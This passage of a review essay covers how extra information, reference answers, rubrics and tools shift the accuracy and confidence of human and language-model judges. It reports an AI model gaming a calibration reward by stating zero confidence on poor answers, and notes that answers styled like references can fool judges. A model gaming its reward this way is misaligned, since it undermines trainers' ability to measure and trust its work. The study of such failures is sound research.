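Most of these agents were answering questions, while a judge has to decide whether someone else's answer is acceptable. A wrong search result will usually make an agent's own answer wrong, but a judge who believes it may still correctly reject an answer that has a different fault. The result does harm when it supports an error in the answer or contradicts something the answer got right. The answer also gives the judge a second source to compare with the tool's output. The adoption and override rates above therefore don't estimate how often a tool would make a judge's verdict wrong.

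In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models 916 pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and asked whether each function was safe. Some audits included notes from an automatic code analyser. True notes raised accuracy by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. False notes that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

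These models were therefore most vulnerable to being told that nothing was wrong, much like film readers who took the absence of a mark as reassurance. They handled false alarms better than the writing model in Kumar's experiment, which was revising the work rather than judging it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change a judging agent's verdict even when the agent can inspect the evidence, and that suppressing the influence of such claims can also remove helpful corrections.

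## How extra evidence can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Most of the aids that misled judges in the last two sections were wrong, but true information can also fail to help a judge, or even make the judge's decisions worse. A judge with limited time may miss an important fact among all the others. Irrelevant facts may also reduce the weight a judge gives to relevant ones, even when the judge has read them all, which psychologists call *dilution*. Or the judge may become more confident in a verdict that is no more likely to be right. People often call all of these problems "information overload", but they have different causes. Dilution and growing confidence even have opposite effects, since dilution makes a judgement more cautious.

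### More than a judge can use

The standard account of overload, which the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert set out in 1967, describes an inverted U. Decisions get better as information increases, until the judge cannot process any more, and then they get worse.

Extra evidence can make judges worse, rather than just stop helping, when they can't easily tell which of it is useful. Suppose a judge has time to read four documents and receives four useful ones. If four irrelevant documents are added and the judge can't tell which are useful before reading them, the four they read will include only two useful ones on average. A judge who could pick out the useful documents would lose nothing, so the harm depends on both how much material there is and how hard it is to sort.

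The evidence that more information makes decisions worse is disputed. In 1974 Jacoby, Speller and Kohn had participants choose between brands, and varied both the number of brands and the number of facts about each. They concluded that people with more information chose worse but felt more satisfied. J. Edward Russo replied that the analysis had confused the effect of more facts with the effect of more brands, since picking the best brand is harder when there are more of them, whatever participants know about each. After accounting for the number of brands, Russo found that more facts per brand helped people choose.

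Overload may also explain a surprising result about transparency. People often recommend showing users how an aid works so that they can catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in a series of experiments. The 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw only the formula's estimate, while others also saw the weight it gave each fact.

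People who saw the workings of the two-fact formula were better at predicting its estimates but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Nothing in the workings was false, unlike the persuasive wrong explanations that mislead fact-checkers. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had drawn attention away from the apartments. When they pointed out the apartments' unusual features in a later experiment, the disadvantage largely went away. Both groups had the formula's help, so the experiments show that explaining an aid can do harm, but not that people would have done better without the aid.

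### Irrelevant facts

The best-known experiments on dilution are by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981). Tetlock and Boettger (1989) describe the basic result from this line of work in *Accountability*. People who learned only how many hours a week a student studied (3 or 31) made strong predictions about the student's grades. People who also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, made more moderate predictions.

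By the rules of probability, an irrelevant fact should not change an estimate. If a student's study hours make high grades four times as likely as low ones, the probability of high grades is 80%. A fact that is equally common among strong and weak students multiplies those four-to-one odds by one, so the probability stays at 80%. Someone who instead averages the two pieces of evidence, counting the irrelevant one as 50%, ends up at 65%. A judge who averages evidence of a fault in the same way, and rejects work only when at least 70% sure, would accept a faulty item because irrelevant evidence lowered the estimate from 80% to 65%.

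Making people answerable for their judgements does not necessarily help. Tetlock and Boettger told some of their 160 students that they would have to justify their predictions. Irrelevant facts diluted these students' predictions more than the others'. General caution does not explain this well, because these students also responded more strongly to additional relevant facts. They seem to have tried harder to use all the information without getting better at telling which of it was useful.

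The effect may be less robust than these studies suggest. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the grade prediction task with 796 participants and found no dilution. They preregistered the study and varied the materials so that the result would not depend on one particular description. Dilution could still occur elsewhere, but this test was much larger than Tetlock and Boettger's, which had ten students in each condition.

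When dilution does occur, it may be because people sensibly assume that others mention facts that matter, as they usually try to do in conversation. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that this assumption partly explains the results, and reports dilution in judgements of a product. Someone who hears about a student's plants from an experimenter might reasonably suppose that the plants have something to do with grades. Tetlock and Boettger told students that they might not find the information useful, which should have weakened this assumption, though perhaps not removed it. The assumption is much less reasonable when nobody chose the facts. A search tool returns passages because they match a query, so when it shows an irrelevant document to a person or a language-model judge, this doesn't suggest that the document matters.

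The effect of irrelevant facts also depends on their content. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that such facts change how well a person seems to fit a category. On this view, a detail that seems atypical of a lazy student weakens the prediction of low grades, while a typical one can strengthen it. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, found that irrelevant personal details about political candidates made people's intentions to vote for them depend less on attitudes to the candidate's party. This effect was stronger when the details were of a kind that is usually informative, which suggests that an irrelevant test result may distract a checker more than an obviously irrelevant remark.

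Dilution doesn't always make judgements less accurate. If hours of study predict grades only loosely, people who make extreme predictions from study hours are overconfident, and a few irrelevant details may accidentally bring their predictions closer to the truth. Most of these experiments measured how far predictions moved, not whether they were right.

### Growing surer

Stuart Oskamp's 1965 study is the classic demonstration that confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. Thirty-two judges, including eight clinical psychologists, read a real patient's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the patient's behaviour and attitudes and rated their confidence in each answer. Their accuracy never rose much above chance, but their confidence kept rising. By the end, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and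 Decision Making*, more than 90% of the judges were overconfident. All the questions were about one patient, though, and an unusual patient could have misled every judge in the same way.

The psychologist Paul Slovic found much the same with experts at predicting horse races. In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, he described how eight handicappers chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they most wanted from a list of 88, then ranked the horses in past races using each amount of information. Average accuracy was the same throughout, though three of the eight got worse with more information and two got better. All eight became more confident. Slovic also had them judge races a second time, and their rankings changed more between attempts when they had more information.

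The handicappers had picked the facts themselves and could have ignored all but their favourite five, so an ideal judge would have done at least as well with forty facts as with five. With more facts, the handicappers grew more confident but less consistent. Their inconsistency suggests that they were trying to use more facts than they could combine reliably, which is the limited capacity described above.

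*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three more studies of this kind. In one, college football experts predicted games between unnamed teams, starting with six statistics per team and receiving six more at a time until they had thirty. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions* (Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds, 2011), Turkish students, who mostly knew little about English football, predicted 32 cup matches, then predicted 19 of them again after seeing the half-time scores.

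| Study | Correct, with less and more information | Confidence, with less and more information |
|---|---|---|
| Oskamp, one patient | 26% → 28% | 33% → 53% |
| Slovic, horse races | 17% → 17% | 19% → over 30% |
| Tsai and colleagues, American football | 63% → 67% | 68% → 79% |
| Ayton and colleagues, English football | 62.5% → 60% | 67% → 70% |

The accuracy figures for the horse races come from Collins's *Additional information*, and all the American football figures come from The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). The pattern of confidence rising without accuracy is fairly consistent across very different tasks, which makes it better supported than dilution. The small fall in accuracy in the English football study could easily be due to chance.

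The American football experts did improve slightly, so it is worth asking whether the extra accuracy made up for the extra overconfidence. One way to tell is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For someone who always states the same confidence *c* and is right a share *p* of the time, the average score is

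**p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²**

If every expert had stated the average confidence for every game, the score would have been 0.236 with either six or thirty statistics. The experts were right a little more often with thirty, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit.

Misplaced confidence also causes practical problems, because people use confidence to decide what to do next. Suppose an organisation asks for a second opinion whenever a judge is less than 75% sure. It would get a second opinion on a typical football prediction made with six statistics but not on one made with thirty, even though predictions made with thirty would still be wrong one time in three.

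Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on their ability to use additional information. According to The Health Care Blog's account, a larger collection of facts also makes it easier to find some that fit what one already thinks. Another likely cause is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose one statistic makes a team 60% likely to win, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If three more statistics merely reflect the same underlying strength, the chance should stay at 60%, but someone who treats all four as independent multiplies their odds together and ends up 84% sure. Economists have also found that people tend to read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, so a long list of weak clues is particularly likely to make them overconfident.

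### When knowing more helps

In the studies above, extra information mostly had little effect on accuracy. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports that it could make predictions worse. In four experiments, participants predicted professional basketball games from each team's win record and the half-time score. Half of them also saw the teams' names. Basketball fans who knew the names were more confident, but people who saw the names were less accurate because they relied less on the statistics. This was partly because they tended to back familiar teams against the odds. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still thought the names had helped.

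Team names can be relevant, unlike a student's plants. A fan may know that a star player is injured, for example. But the names brought to mind a weaker basis for prediction, which people used in place of a stronger one. Ayton's Turkish students also relied on familiarity, but half-time scores reduced its influence. When the score favoured the team they didn't know, they picked the familiar team in 25 of 42 cases, down from all 42 before. So people do respond to good evidence that contradicts a hunch, but not always enough.

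Just thinking about more details can have a similar effect. Kelly (2014) described twenty experiments in which 11,246 people predicted sports results. Some picked only the winner, while others also predicted details such as the score. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports that people who think about the details first give less weight to the facts that best predict the winner. The experiments mostly measured whether predictions matched the betting-market favourite, which is a reasonable standard but doesn't show whether the predictions were correct.

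Avoiding information is still not a good general policy. *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) discusses forecasting errors that arise because people gather too little relevant information. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) reports that people overestimate how much they will look at before deciding. They may therefore ask for more than they will use, and some of the material in a thick file may neither help nor hurt their judgment.

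More information can even reduce overconfidence. In an experiment from the 1980s, people gave a range that they were 90% sure contained an unknown quantity. With more information, their predictions became more accurate and their ranges wider, so they were less overconfident. How the question is asked may matter. Stating a range requires people to think about how far off the answer could be, while people who pick a winner and then rate their confidence may think mainly of reasons for their pick.

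In experiments on everyday decisions about diabetes, people made worse decisions when they received new information about causes. When they first assessed what they already knew, the information improved their decisions. The researchers suggest that people who notice the gaps in their knowledge use new information to fill them.

### Agents with search and with code

Language models can state their confidence too, and researchers have started to measure how tools affect it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search with running code, using the small open model Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers tested the model without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training that rewarded it for right answers reached with the tool. The search questions came from two factual sets, NQ and HotpotQA, the second of which requires combining several facts. The code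 questions were mathematics problems from the AIME competition and the MATH-500 collection.

Xuan and colleagues measured the model's average stated confidence on only the questions it got wrong in all three setups, so that the comparison would cover the same questions each time. Lower confidence is better here, since all these answers were wrong.

| Questions and tool | Correct without tool | Correct after training with tool | Confidence when wrong, without tool | Confidence when wrong, after training with tool |
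|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 88% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 86% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 97% | 87% |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% | 19.8% | 97% | 88% |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 97% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident in them. Instructions alone, without the training, shifted confidence in the same directions, but by less. With only instructions, being able to run code also lowered the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%.

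With search, the model was more confident in its errors on both NQ and HotpotQA, but these figures do not quite show that its calibration got worse overall. Search also made the model right more often, and a model that correctly becomes more confident after searching will be more confident on some questions it still gets wrong. If the model without tools was about as sure of all its answers as of the wrong ones in the table, it overstated its chances of being right by roughly 72 points on NQ and 67 on HotpotQA. After training with search, the gaps were about 53 and 70 points. On this rough estimate, calibration improved on NQ and got slightly worse on HotpotQA.

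Code made the model less overconfident, but the model had started out very overconfident and was still 87–89% sure of answers that were wrong.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A program that fails returns an error message, which clearly shows that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, even when it doesn't answer the question. The passages it returns often share words with the question, so the model may mistake them for support. The researchers also suggest that the model treats the mere fact of having searched as a reason for confidence. A person may likewise become more confident just from having spent an hour reading a file.

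This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so some of the difference may come from the subject rather than the tool. A better test would use a search engine that displays a message when it finds nothing relevant. Error messages also reveal only some mistakes, because a program can run without error and still calculate the wrong thing. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested often passed on wrong numbers from such programs.

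### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues then tried to remove the overconfidence with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The agents stated a confidence between 0 and 100 with each answer, and the rewards depended on both. An obvious reward gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score. With confidence *q* on a scale from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

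The weakness of this reward is that any answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong. A model can therefore avoid penalties by giving poor answers and stating zero confidence in them. The 3-billion-parameter model did something like this. Its stated confidence became very accurate, but the share of NQ questions it got right fell from 43% to 22%.

The researchers' own version keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

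**right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)**

**wrong answer: −β₂ × q²**

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the model's stated confidence, *q*, affects the reward. A right answer now always scores at least one point and a wrong one never scores more than zero, so giving up on a question no longer scores as well as answering it correctly. If the two weights are equal, the reward also encourages honesty, because the expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right is highest when *q* = *p*. If β₂ is larger than β₁, the model does best by stating a confidence below *p*.

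Xuan and colleagues tested this using *expected calibration error*. They sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.15 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.29 to 0.11 for a newer 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in the first two models and fell by less than half a point in the third.

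A model could achieve some of this improvement by lowering its confidence on every answer, which would not help anyone decide which answers to check. The study therefore also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On NQ, training raised this from 60% to 70% for the 3-billion model. The model became modestly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its confidence on NQ still exceeded its accuracy by about 30 percentage points. On the AIME problems, where the agents used code, calibration error fell but stayed above 0.5. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the size of the effects may not carry over.

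Better evidence seems to have helped about as much as the training. In the main SimpleQA test, agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the 3-billion-parameter model answered 35% of the questions correctly. With a live web search and no calibration training, it answered 76% correctly, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 24 points.

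## What documents, reference answers and rubrics do to language-model judges

Developers usually aid a language-model judge by adding text to its prompt, such as the document an answer came from, a reference answer or a list of criteria. Kumar and colleagues, whose repair loop showed how much damage an uninformed judge's reports can do, also measured how such texts affect the judge's verdicts. In most of their tests, they kept the model and its instructions the same and changed only the material it saw.

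### Source documents

The source document was by far the most useful aid. In one test, three judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims was supported by a source document. Without the document, their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587, not much better than chance. With it, they scored 0.775 to 0.795. The cheapest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose from 0.575 to 0.795 when given the document. Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much, scored only 0.587 without it. A better model can't find a contradiction with a text it hasn't seen, unless it already knows the facts. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%.

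The document didn't help everywhere. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents and from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues, and either gain could be due to chance. When the judge could see the English sentence behind a translation, it found 7 percentage points fewer of the marked errors in German and 11 points fewer in Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English text drew the judge's attention to whether the translation kept the meaning, and that the judge reads German and Russian less well. These two figures measure only sensitivity, so the judge might not be worse overall if it also raised fewer false alarms.

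### A correct summary that made the judge worse

Many developers already have a correct answer for each test item, and they may give the judge this reference answer instead of the source or alongside it. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 310 machine-written news summaries, using a human-written summary of each article as the reference. About half of the 632 sentences in the machine-written summaries contained an error.

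| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |
| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |

Giving the judge the reference as well as the article lowered its balanced accuracy by 15 points compared with the article alone, even though the reference contained no errors. The reference made little difference when the judge didn't have the article. The judge still did better with both texts than with neither.

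The judge became stricter, which would make it flag more sentences of both kinds, but it also became worse at telling correct sentences from faulty ones. If its underlying error scores for the two kinds follow bell curves of equal width, a judge given only the article and strict enough to catch 93% of the errors would wrongly flag about 48% of the correct sentences. The judge given both the article and the reference wrongly flagged 70%.

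The likely reason is that a reference summary leaves out most of the article, so a correct sentence can have support in the article but none in the reference. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article for the right passage. They did not test this explanation directly, but the judge given both texts behaved more like the judge given only the reference than like the judge given only the article.

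References worked much better on questions with one right answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the passage raised accuracy by about 5 points. Part of the reference's advantage is that right answers repeat it, which makes them easy to approve. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

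The two tasks differ in how strongly a mismatch with the reference indicates a fault. Suppose that in the first task, faulty sentences never match the reference and half of the correct ones do. A faulty sentence is then only twice as likely as a correct one to lack a match. Suppose that in the second task, wrong answers never match and 98% of right answers do, as they might when there is only one right answer. A wrong answer is then fifty times as likely as a right one to lack a match. A judge that treats every mismatch as a fault will therefore do well on the second task and badly on the first.

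Exam marking fits this account. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges marked exam answers with and without a marking scheme, and nearly all of the scheme's effect came from the official answer. Judges scored too generously and disagreed more without the scheme. Small models that used it gave almost the same scores as the most expensive models. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than accuracy, though, because judges can make the same mistake.

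The result on news summaries calls for some caution. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and tested the reference summaries with one judge model on one collection of articles. A second language model decided whether the judge's complaints matched the marked errors, and no person checked its decisions. However, repeating the runs with both texts gave nearly the same scores, and the judge's results with no aid, with the article and with the reference stayed in the same order under a stricter way of matching complaints to errors.

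The team also recorded its predictions before most runs, but outsiders cannot check the private record. Of the 81 predictions it tested, only 32 met the thresholds it had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Both predictions about reference summaries succeeded. Most of the numerical predictions from the team's general theory failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

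### Wrong and incomplete documents

Search systems sometimes retrieve the wrong document. To test how this affects a judge, Kumar and colleagues replaced each source with one of similar length from a different item. Without any source, the judge caught 61% of the marked errors and raised 12.4 false positives per error-free answer. With the wrong source, it caught 76% and raised 20.9. With the true source, it caught 92% and raised 7.5. These false-positive counts are high partly because the judge read each answer three times and every complaint counted.

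The higher sensitivity with the wrong document isn't much of a benefit. That document contained no information about the errors, so the judge probably just flagged more problems overall, and some of them happened to be real errors.

A document can also be correct but incomplete. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge whether an assistant had properly used what a user said in earlier conversations. Each of the 403 scenarios had one good response and one faulty one. The judges wrongly flagged 22.1% of the good responses when they saw only the user's final request, and 30.6% when they also saw the six turns just before it. With the full history, the four judges whose results the study reports separately wrongly flagged about 13%.

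The recent turns also raised the share of faulty responses that those four judges recognised from about 47% to 57%, so having part of the history was about as good overall as having none. In a further test on 50 scenarios, deleting the turns that contained the relevant information raised the false-alarm rate by 55 percentage points, while deleting the same number of unrelated turns changed it by only 2. A judge that can't see an earlier request probably mistakes a response that respects it for an unfounded guess.

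Showing judges only the relevant turns didn't solve the problem either. They wrongly flagged 24% of good responses, compared with 12.5% when they saw the whole history with the same turns highlighted. The surrounding conversation seems to help a judge work out whether an old preference still applies. All the conversations were synthetic, so real ones might give different numbers.

In each of these cases, the judge seems to treat the text in front of it as complete. It flags a summary sentence that the reference doesn't mention, a claim that an unrelated document doesn't support, or a choice that the visible conversation doesn't explain. These language-model judges more often took missing support as a sign of a fault, whereas film readers who were reassured by unmarked films made the opposite error.

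### Extra steps before the verdict

Some aids give the judge an extra step instead of new information. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge that did not have the source. When they added a detector that looked for contradictions within the answer, the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.648 to 0.299. An answer can contradict its source without contradicting itself, so a check for internal consistency was unlikely to find most of these errors.

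However, the detector also cut false positives from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, a proportionally larger drop than the one in sensitivity. The judge may therefore have flagged less text without becoming worse at telling good text from bad. It still missed 70% of errors, which matters to someone who uses it to catch them.

Asking the judge to restate the source before giving its verdict had a smaller effect. On summaries of long documents, it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. The judge did no better when it restated its instructions at similar length instead, so the drop may have come from writing a long passage before the verdict rather than from details the restatements left out. On short question-answering items, restating the source made almost no difference.

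The form of the evidence mattered too. Kumar and colleagues built a separate checking program that maps each claim to the sentences that support or contradict it. When they gave the judge this map as text, sensitivity rose from 93% to 98%, but false positives rose from 3.4 to 18.4 per error-free answer. The program did well with the map on similar material, so the map contained useful information that the language model couldn't use well.

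Even the question can make a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when it saw the question and answer, and 0.790 when it saw only the answer. With the question, it wrongly flagged 54% of right answers, compared with 20% without it. Kumar and colleagues had expected the judge to do worse without the question. They suspect that the question led it to produce its own answer and use that as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain some of the gap.

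*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested having judges answer each question first and then use their own answers as references when grading others. Judges did better on the questions they had answered correctly and worse on the others, where they tended to penalise right answers. Because this method adds no outside information, it gives judges little protection on the questions where they most need help.

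### Answers that resemble the reference

A reference can also mislead a judge when a bad answer resembles the reference. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes five biases that references, rubrics and background material can produce.

| Bias | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Format bias | Favours answers that share the reference's wording or layout, whatever their quality |
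| Solution fixation | Marks down valid answers that take a different approach from the reference |
| Stereotype amplification | Rewards content that fits a stereotype suggested by the background material, even where the context contradicts it |
| Criteria loophole | Overlooks faults that the rubric does not mention |
| Criteria entanglement | Gives similar scores on separate criteria, so that one strength hides other weaknesses |

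To see how much this matters, the researchers had a language model rewrite the worse response in each of 1,056 pairs to look more like the reference, or to suit the rubric, without changing its meaning. Six judges then scored the responses with and without the aid. The table shows how often they ranked the pairs correctly, averaged across the six judges.

| Pairs and aid | Without the aid | With the aid |
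|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, reference | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Rewritten to resemble the reference | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary pairs, rubric | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Rewritten to suit the rubric | 67.9% | 66.9% |

On ordinary pairs, references helped all six judges and rubrics helped five. On the rewritten pairs, each aid hurt all six. These losses were small, and some may be due to chance, since one percentage point is about eleven pairs. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the rewriting itself, which lowered accuracy by 8 points even when the judges had no reference.

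On these averages, a reference would do more harm than good only if more than about two thirds of the pairs had been rewritten in this way. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the threshold was about one pair in nine, because the reference helped it by 0.6 points on ordinary pairs and hurt it by 4.5 on rewritten ones. Few answers will resemble a reference this closely by accident. The share could rise if developers train a model on such a judge's scores, since the model would learn to produce answers that score well.

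The rewriting may also have made some of the worse responses clearer by giving them the structure of a good answer, in which case the judge was partly right to score them higher. This matters less in a second set of tests, where the judge had to find an error in a solution to a mathematics problem. After the researchers rewrote the solutions in the style of the official ones, GPT-4o-mini failed to find 55% of the errors it had located before, compared with 8% for unaltered solutions. This shows that a solution's style can easily distract a judge, but not whether the judge would have done better without the official solution.

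### When rubrics help and when they hurt

A rubric breaks one judgement into several smaller ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether this helps judges evaluate research agents, which search for information and write long reports. The researchers copied reports and records of the agents' work and planted one fault in each copy. A judge scored the original and the copy separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher. The table shows the success rates when judges assessed a report or work record one part at a time.

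| Judge | Report, no rubric | Report, rubric | Work record, no rubric | Work record, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 34.0% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.8% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 56.9% | 55.7% | 55.4% |

Rubrics helped every judge with the reports, by up to 33.7 percentage points. On the work records, they made almost no difference to the two stronger judges and made the two weaker ones worse. Some of the gain on reports may come from the test counting ties as failures. Judges without a rubric gave one overall score, while the score with a rubric was an average of several, which made a tie between the original and the copy less likely.

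Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results on work records to the extra demands a rubric places on the judge. The judge has to read a long record, connect evidence from different steps, keep similar criteria apart and give several consistent scores, which may well be too much for a weak judge. But record length can't be the whole explanation, because a rubric made the weaker judges less accurate even when they assessed the steps one at a time. When GPT-5.4 scored whole records at once, a rubric raised its success rate from 22.9% to 37.1%.

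The quality of the rubric matters at least as much as the strength of the judge. In *RubricBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 was right on 51.5% of a set of comparisons without a rubric, 54.6% with a model-generated rubric and 82.9% with a human-written one. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2%, 46.7% and 73.4%. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, therefore did much better with a human-written rubric than GPT-5.1 did with a generated one. Generated rubrics helped both models in this test, but they can also reduce accuracy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

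Criteria can also interfere with one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria it is assessing, even when the response stays the same. In *RubricEval* (2026), judges did better assessing one criterion at a time than working through a whole checklist.

However, assessing criteria separately can lead judges to report faults that do not exist. Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 faults. Judges that assessed all the criteria together reported no more than about 15, no matter how many there were. Assessing each criterion separately removed that limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. With many criteria, these false positives add up, as false alarms from several independent checks do.

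A list of possible faults can have a similar effect by encouraging the judge to look for all of them. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a catalogue of 25 types of requirement on an instruction-following task, the share of violations it found rose by 8 percentage points, but its false-positive rate rose by 19 points, lowering balanced accuracy by nearly 6 points. By contrast, on questions answered from retrieved passages, telling the judge the requirements for the answer removed 3.6 false positives per error-free answer. Unlike with a general catalogue, a judge can use a statement of the task's requirements to work out what it can let pass.

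Making a rubric clearer doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers clarified existing rubrics without using any human judgements. Language-model judges then agreed more with one another, but not more with people. A team that measured only agreement between its judges would think the rubric had improved, with misplaced confidence like that of the horse-race handicappers.

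*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple program could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the text of the rubric alone. This could be because the wording of a criterion pushes judges towards a verdict, but the same program would also beat chance at predicting a perfect judge's verdicts, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others.

### Irrelevant text and ignored instructions

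Irrelevant text does much less damage than the experiments on dilution in people would suggest. When Kumar and colleagues hid the true source among two, five or ten irrelevant documents, the judge's sensitivity fell from 92% to 90%, 89% and 87%. Even with ten irrelevant documents, the judge kept about 84% of the sensitivity it had gained from the source. Replacing the true source with an irrelevant document therefore does far more harm than adding irrelevant documents to it.

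Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found similar resistance in 13 models that judged whether users' requests were unsafe. Some requests used slang or mentioned events too recent for most of the models to know. A correct explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average score by 0.06 on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. An explanation from a different request did not notably lower the score.

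The judges often ignored relevant text as well, which makes this resistance less reassuring. On a second set of requests, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, they kept more than 70% of their verdicts whichever explanation they received, and correct explanations gave no consistent benefit. Many of the judges probably already understood these requests. Average scores can also stay stable when individual verdicts change in opposite directions and cancel out.

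The judges also often failed to follow a new safety policy. The researchers changed the definition of an unsafe request, for example by counting any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, following the new definitions required changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the original policy had almost no effect on their accuracy. When the researchers kept the same rules but called the two categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could evidently apply the new rules, but when the categories were called "safe" and "unsafe", they kept using the idea of safety they had learned in training.

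Judges may ignore a reference answer for the same reason. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly against the reference, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were drawn at random from other questions. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and most of the judges' errors were rejections of answers that matched the wrong reference.

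More plausible replacement answers reduced accuracy less, and GPT-4o still scored 77.1% with them. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was an answer the judge believed. Agents with altered search results showed a similar pattern. Reasoning helped on the science questions with random replacements, where one version of Qwen3-30B scored 49.3% and another that reasoned first scored 85.2%.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set of questions. Following the reference this closely is useful when it contains information the judge lacks, such as a recent change in the facts. But such a judge would also fail a right answer if the reference was wrong by mistake, whereas GPT-4o, which follows the reference less closely, might sometimes accept that answer.

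## What happens when language models check with web search and code

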